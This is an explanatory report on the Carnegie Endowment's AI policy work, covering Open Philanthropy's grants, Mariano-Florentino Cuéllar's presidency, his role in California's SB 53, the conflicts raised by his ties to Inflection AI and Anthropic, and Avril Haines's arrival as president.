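Open Philanthropy has been one of the largest funders of work on AI risk since 2015, and some people worry that it has too much influence over AI policy. If one funder supports many of the think tanks that officials consult, those officials may hear the same priorities from several seemingly independent sources. In July 2024, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended $300,000 for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, to promote international cooperation on AI risks, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for International Governance Innovation*.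 The think tank's founder and chair, Jim Balsillie, was also a Carnegie trustee at the time. This overlap is not improper, but it shows how small the field is.

Open Philanthropy's AI grants are a tiny part of Carnegie's income, which includes gifts from dozens of other donors, and Carnegie could lose the grants without much trouble. This is a good answer to the charge that the funder controls Carnegie. It is a weaker answer for Sheehan's project, because a few hundred thousand dollars a year may decide whether such a project exists.

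Sheehan's findings don't seem tailored to a funder's wishes, though. He found that Chinese experts are skeptical of an international agreement to slow AI down, and that Beijing's interest in safety is tied to competition. Those findings are unlikely to please someone hoping for such an agreement. The grants probably influenced which country and which questions Carnegie studied more than what its scholars concluded.

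Karnofsky's appointment may have mattered more than the money. It gave him a platform at a respected foreign policy institution for a framework that he had helped create and that AI companies were already using. By his account, Carnegie's leaders wanted that work, so the influence depended on their own interest in AI risk as well as on his network.

Open Philanthropy also has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and gives a lot of attention to threats to humanity's survival. Other funders with ties to the movement have given Carnegie more for nuclear policy than Open Philanthropy has for AI. In its 2024 annual report, Carnegie thanks Founders Pledge for more than $2.5 million to study how to prevent a conflict between the United States and Russia or China from escalating catastrophically. That is more than twice the two AI grants combined.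 Effective Ventures gave at least $200,000 for research on nuclear escalation, and Longview Philanthropy gave the Nuclear Policy Program between $100,000 and $249,999.

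## What changed under Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and what has happened since?

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of Carnegie from November 2021 to June 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar*. Carnegie became more active on AI in those years, but Cuéllar and units outside the technology program did much of the best-known work. In August 2026 he joined Anthropic, which is part of the AI industry that Carnegie's scholars study. Avril Haines, a former head of US intelligence, took over at Carnegie in September.

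### A judge with an interest in AI

Cuéllar came to Carnegie from the California Supreme Court. A native of Matamoros, Mexico, he moved to the United States at 14 and joined the Stanford faculty in 2001, according to Social Science Space's *‘Tino’ Cuéllar Named Director of the Center for Advanced Study* (2026). He ran Stanford's institute for international studies before becoming a justice in 2015. In nearly seven years on the court, he wrote opinions on many subjects, including technology and privacy, and kept teaching.

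Cuéllar already cared about AI governance when Carnegie's trustees chose him as president in 2021, a year before ChatGPT made it a popular subject. He had directed the Stanford Cyber Initiative and began organizing classes on AI nearly a decade ago, according to Anthropic. *Who is Tino Cuéllar* (Pho, 2026) describes him as on the way to being AI's "global diplomat" before Anthropic was founded, also in 2021.

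### The AI work of those years

Cuéllar's most lasting change was probably opening Carnegie California, an office in Palo Alto, in June 2023, with Ian Klaus as its founding director. Cuéllar said that Carnegie had to reach "key decisionmakers beyond our nation's capital", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). The launch announcement lists technology governance alongside relations across the Pacific, climate change, migration and democracy, but doesn't mention AI.

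The AI work followed soon after. The office now surveys Californians about AI, most recently in 2026. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie California*, an earlier survey found that Californians expected AI to significantly affect their work, communities and democracy, and that many were anxious and unsure about what those effects would be.

Carnegie California's 2024 workshops for officials from four states match a plan that Cuéllar described that year in a talk at George Washington University. He was assembling a working group for states to share ideas about AI, according to The GW Hatchet, the university's student newspaper. He thought states and cities might regulate everyday uses of AI better than the federal government could, because they can fit the rules to local needs. He also warned Congress that federal rules might leave American start-ups less able to compete abroad.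 Cuéllar deserves credit for the office and perhaps for the idea of the workshops, but Klaus's team, which is separate from the technology program, ran them.

The 2024 joint paper on open AI models is the work most clearly attributable to the technology program. When a developer releases a model openly, anyone can download its weights and modify it. This helps researchers and small companies, but the developer can't take the model back if someone misuses it. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* that the conflict between the "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps was receding, and set out what the two sides agreed on and what they still had to settle.

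Carnegie's website files the paper under the technology program. Jon Bateman, now the program's co-director, was presumably the lead author, since he is listed first and the other 17 authors are in alphabetical order. Cuéllar, Dan Baer and Matt Sheehan also signed it, as did outsiders such as Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and Janet Napolitano, a former secretary of homeland security. Getting such a mixed group to sign one text is an achievement, but it's unclear whether the paper changed any government's or company's policy.

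Carnegie's part in the British-led international assessment of AI risk is less clear. It says it had experience of "incubating and promoting" the assessment, which could mean anything from proposing the idea to hosting a few meetings. Its scholars also worked on a permanent home for the assessment at the UN. The General Assembly agreed in 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI, but this doesn't show how much of the design came from Carnegie, let alone from the program.

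The Asia Program's scholars ran the talks between Chinese and American AI experts. Such talks are private, so outsiders rely mostly on what participants choose to tell them. Baer (2026) writes in *Mission over Model* that over two years of unofficial meetings with Chinese experts, what had felt like two separate conversations began to overlap in places. The two governments have been slower. Jeffrey Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, criticized both governments and the AI industry for choosing ceremony over action when Trump hosted Xi in September 2026. Prescott was writing for the American Statecraft Program, another part of Carnegie that covers AI.

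### The California report and SB 53

Cuéllar's own work had its clearest result in California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill and asked a group of experts how to regulate the most capable models. Cuéllar led the group with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Their 2025 report informed SB 53, the first US law specifically about AI safety, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*.

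Dastin reports for Reuters, in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, that the law protects whistleblowers at AI companies, requires high-revenue developers to report on their safety standards and on incidents, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can easily afford that fine, so much of the law's force has to come from the disclosures it requires.

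A state group, not Carnegie, produced the report, but the technology program contributed to it. Scott Singer was one of at least 20 authors, and Carnegie California lists the report among its own research. Singer and Bateman later worked on *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on how California should implement the law. This shows how the president's outside work could help the program, since it gave the program's scholars inside knowledge of a subject on which state officials had decisions to make.

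### Did Cuéllar raise Carnegie's profile on AI?

When the Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced Cuéllar's departure, it said that under him it had invested in important areas, including AI, "before they dominated the headlines". Its claims about AI are fairly modest for a farewell press release. Carnegie said it had established new programs on climate and global order under Cuéllar, but only that it had "built expertise" on AI. The first achievement it mentioned was a task force on nuclear proliferation that he co-chaired.

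Better evidence comes from outside Carnegie. California chose Cuéllar, while he was Carnegie's president, to help lead its working group. Holden Karnofsky said he came to Carnegie partly because of Cuéllar's attention to the largest AI risks. The McGovern Foundation, the Tides Foundation and OpenAI, none of which is on the program's older donor list, gave to it in fiscal year 2024. When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test AI models, met in San Francisco in 2024, Cuéllar and Klaus welcomed the director of the American institute and a French minister.

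But a lot of this would probably have happened anyway. Carnegie's cyber project dates from 2015, and the technology program had planned an AI initiative since it began in 2017. The Asia Program hired its four technology scholars over the five years to 2024, which suggests it started investing in the subject around 2019 or 2020, before Cuéllar arrived. Open Philanthropy's first grant for Sheehan's research came only four months into his presidency, so others had probably done most of the preparation.

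ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a year after Cuéllar took over, and governments and foundations suddenly wanted advice on AI. A think tank that already had a technology program would have found it easier to raise money for AI work in 2023 under almost any president.

A fair test would compare how often journalists and officials cited Carnegie and similar institutions, such as Brookings, on AI before and after 2021. Growth at Carnegie alone wouldn't prove much, since interest in AI grew at all of them. Staff numbers don't help either, because Cuéllar, who told his audience in 2024 that Carnegie had "just around 150 people", and Baer, who wrote in 2026 of "nearly 300 researchers", were almost certainly counting different groups.

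There is stronger evidence that Cuéllar made Carnegie's president a figure in AI policy than that he built up its research on AI. Some of that standing was his own. California might well have asked a former state supreme court justice with Stanford connections and a long interest in AI to help lead its group even if he had never worked at Carnegie. He also wrote about AI in his own name. In *A Generative Moment*, an essay for a Microsoft publication, Cuéllar (2023) predicted "soul-searching about our lives and institutions" as AI spread, along with distress and conflict. The research staff stayed when Cuéllar left, but the contacts and invitations that came to him personally may not have.

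### Outside roles

Cuéllar held several other posts that overlapped with Carnegie's work on AI. While leading Carnegie, he chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, which gave money to Carnegie, including its technology program. When a board member also leads a grantee, foundations commonly keep that member out of the grant decision.

Carnegie's biography of Cuéllar also lists him as a board member of Inflection AI, an AI company, and LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to develop safer AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero after chairing the international assessment that Carnegie says it helped to incubate. LawZero's *Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar* describes him as Carnegie's president, so he evidently joined LawZero's board before he left Carnegie. The Inflection seat raises the more obvious problem, because a company's directors have a legal duty to look after its interests,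 which is awkward for the head of an institution that advises governments on regulating such companies.

On 21 January 2026, with about five months left at Carnegie, Cuéllar joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body meant to hold the company to its public benefit mission. The trust selects members of Anthropic's board and advises the company on the benefits and risks of AI, according to Anthropic (2026). Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and no trustee may have a financial stake in it.

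The ban on financial stakes removes the simplest conflict of interest, in which Cuéllar would have made money if Carnegie's work helped Anthropic, but it doesn't remove the conflict of loyalty. In March the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued. For the next three months or so, Cuéllar was both president of a nonpartisan think tank and a trustee overseeing a company that was suing the US government in a dispute about military AI, a subject Carnegie's scholars study.

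Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention any rule on when Cuéllar should step aside from a decision because of his other job. Unless the board reviews the president's disclosure form, Carnegie's disclosure rules work less well for him than for other managers, because the executives reviewing it would normally report to him. Disclosing that he was an Anthropic trustee also wouldn't by itself stop him from deciding which AI projects got general funds.

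Carnegie's website lists *Trust but Verify* among Cuéllar's recent work. If he was still contributing to that report after January 2026, he was advising California on a law that Anthropic has to obey while helping to oversee Anthropic. The company had endorsed the law, so its interests may have been close to the report's aims, but readers would need to know about the connection to judge for themselves.

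### From Carnegie to Anthropic

Carnegie announced on 15 January 2026 that Cuéllar would step down in July. He planned to return to Stanford to run its Knight-Hennessy Scholars Program, which funds graduate students, and its Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. He joined Anthropic's trust six days after the announcement. Carnegie now dates the end of his presidency to June and Reuters dates it to July, though the two dates may be only days apart.

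On 4 August Anthropic named Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments. The company's announcement refers to his directorship of the Stanford center in the past tense, so he may have held it for only a few weeks. He gave up his seat on the trust, though Carnegie's biography still lists it. Anthropic says he remains a professor at Stanford's law school.

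He faced a difficult job. Besides the lawsuit, the Trump administration had recently used export controls to stop Anthropic from selling its strongest models to foreigners, then lifted the ban after about three weeks in return for security commitments. Oren Cass, a conservative think tank founder and friend of Cuéllar's who used to hold bipartisan lunches with him, told Reuters that Cuéllar would be "open-minded" about the administration's positions.

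Cuéllar reports to Daniela Amodei, whose husband, Karnofsky, had made the same move from Carnegie. Carnegie has lost a president and a prominent visiting scholar to the same AI company in about a year and a half. This doesn't mean either of them shaped his work at Carnegie to please a future employer. But some of the program's scholars now study a company whose chief diplomat used to run Carnegie, and they will have to take care to show that this doesn't affect their work.

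### Baer's summer and Haines's arrival

Baer, who had been senior vice president for policy research, ran Carnegie after Cuéllar left. Carnegie listed him as interim president in August, with Corey Hinderstein still overseeing the technology program.

That month Baer published his ideas about what AI might do to Carnegie itself. Funders have started to expect researchers to produce more, reasoning that with AI a report that used to take six months should take much less. Baer thinks this is wrong, and that Carnegie may do its job better by publishing less. Think tanks grew up when good explanations of policy problems were scarce, and AI has made them plentiful. He wants Carnegie to put more effort into fieldwork, primary research, papers that challenge the conventional wisdom, and frameworks that help readers work through complicated problems.

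Baer calls these ideas "emergent intuitions", not a plan, but they matter for a program that depends on restricted gifts. A donor who pays for a report may expect to get it sooner and for less money. Some of the program's better-known work, such as the 2024 report that pulled together hundreds of studies on disinformation, is also the kind Baer thinks AI can speed up or partly replace. The program's private talks with companies would be much harder to automate.

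The program kept publishing during the interval. In mid-September, Leicht and Singer (2026) discussed the problem that AI was advancing too fast for governments and most other institutions to keep up in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

Carnegie's board named Haines the next president on 11 June, and she took office on 28 September. Haines was director of national intelligence from 2021 to 2025 and earlier served as deputy director of the CIA and principal deputy national security advisor. She is a lawyer with a physics degree, and her recent research at Oxford was on the ethics of national security decisions, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Our President*.

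Avril Haines has said little about what she wants from the technology program. In a statement for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), she named "rapid technological change" as one of the world's main problems, along with worsening conflicts and struggling institutions. Neither that statement nor her Carnegie biography sets out a technology agenda. In a November keynote lecture at Harvard Law School, she called for rethinking the international order, according to Harvard Law Today's *Avril Haines calls for rethinking the international order* (2026).

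Haines spent four years running agencies that collect and analyze information on a huge scale, and she probably knows more about AI's use in national security than about its regulation. At an event in April 2024, Emily Harding of the think tank CSIS called her a "true visionary leader" on issues that included technology's effects on intelligence work, according to CSIS's *Global Security Forum 2024* (2024). The praise is weak evidence, because Harding used to work for Haines and was introducing her to an audience. If Haines takes a personal interest in the program, it is more likely to be in its work on AI and security than in the state laws that occupied Cuéllar.
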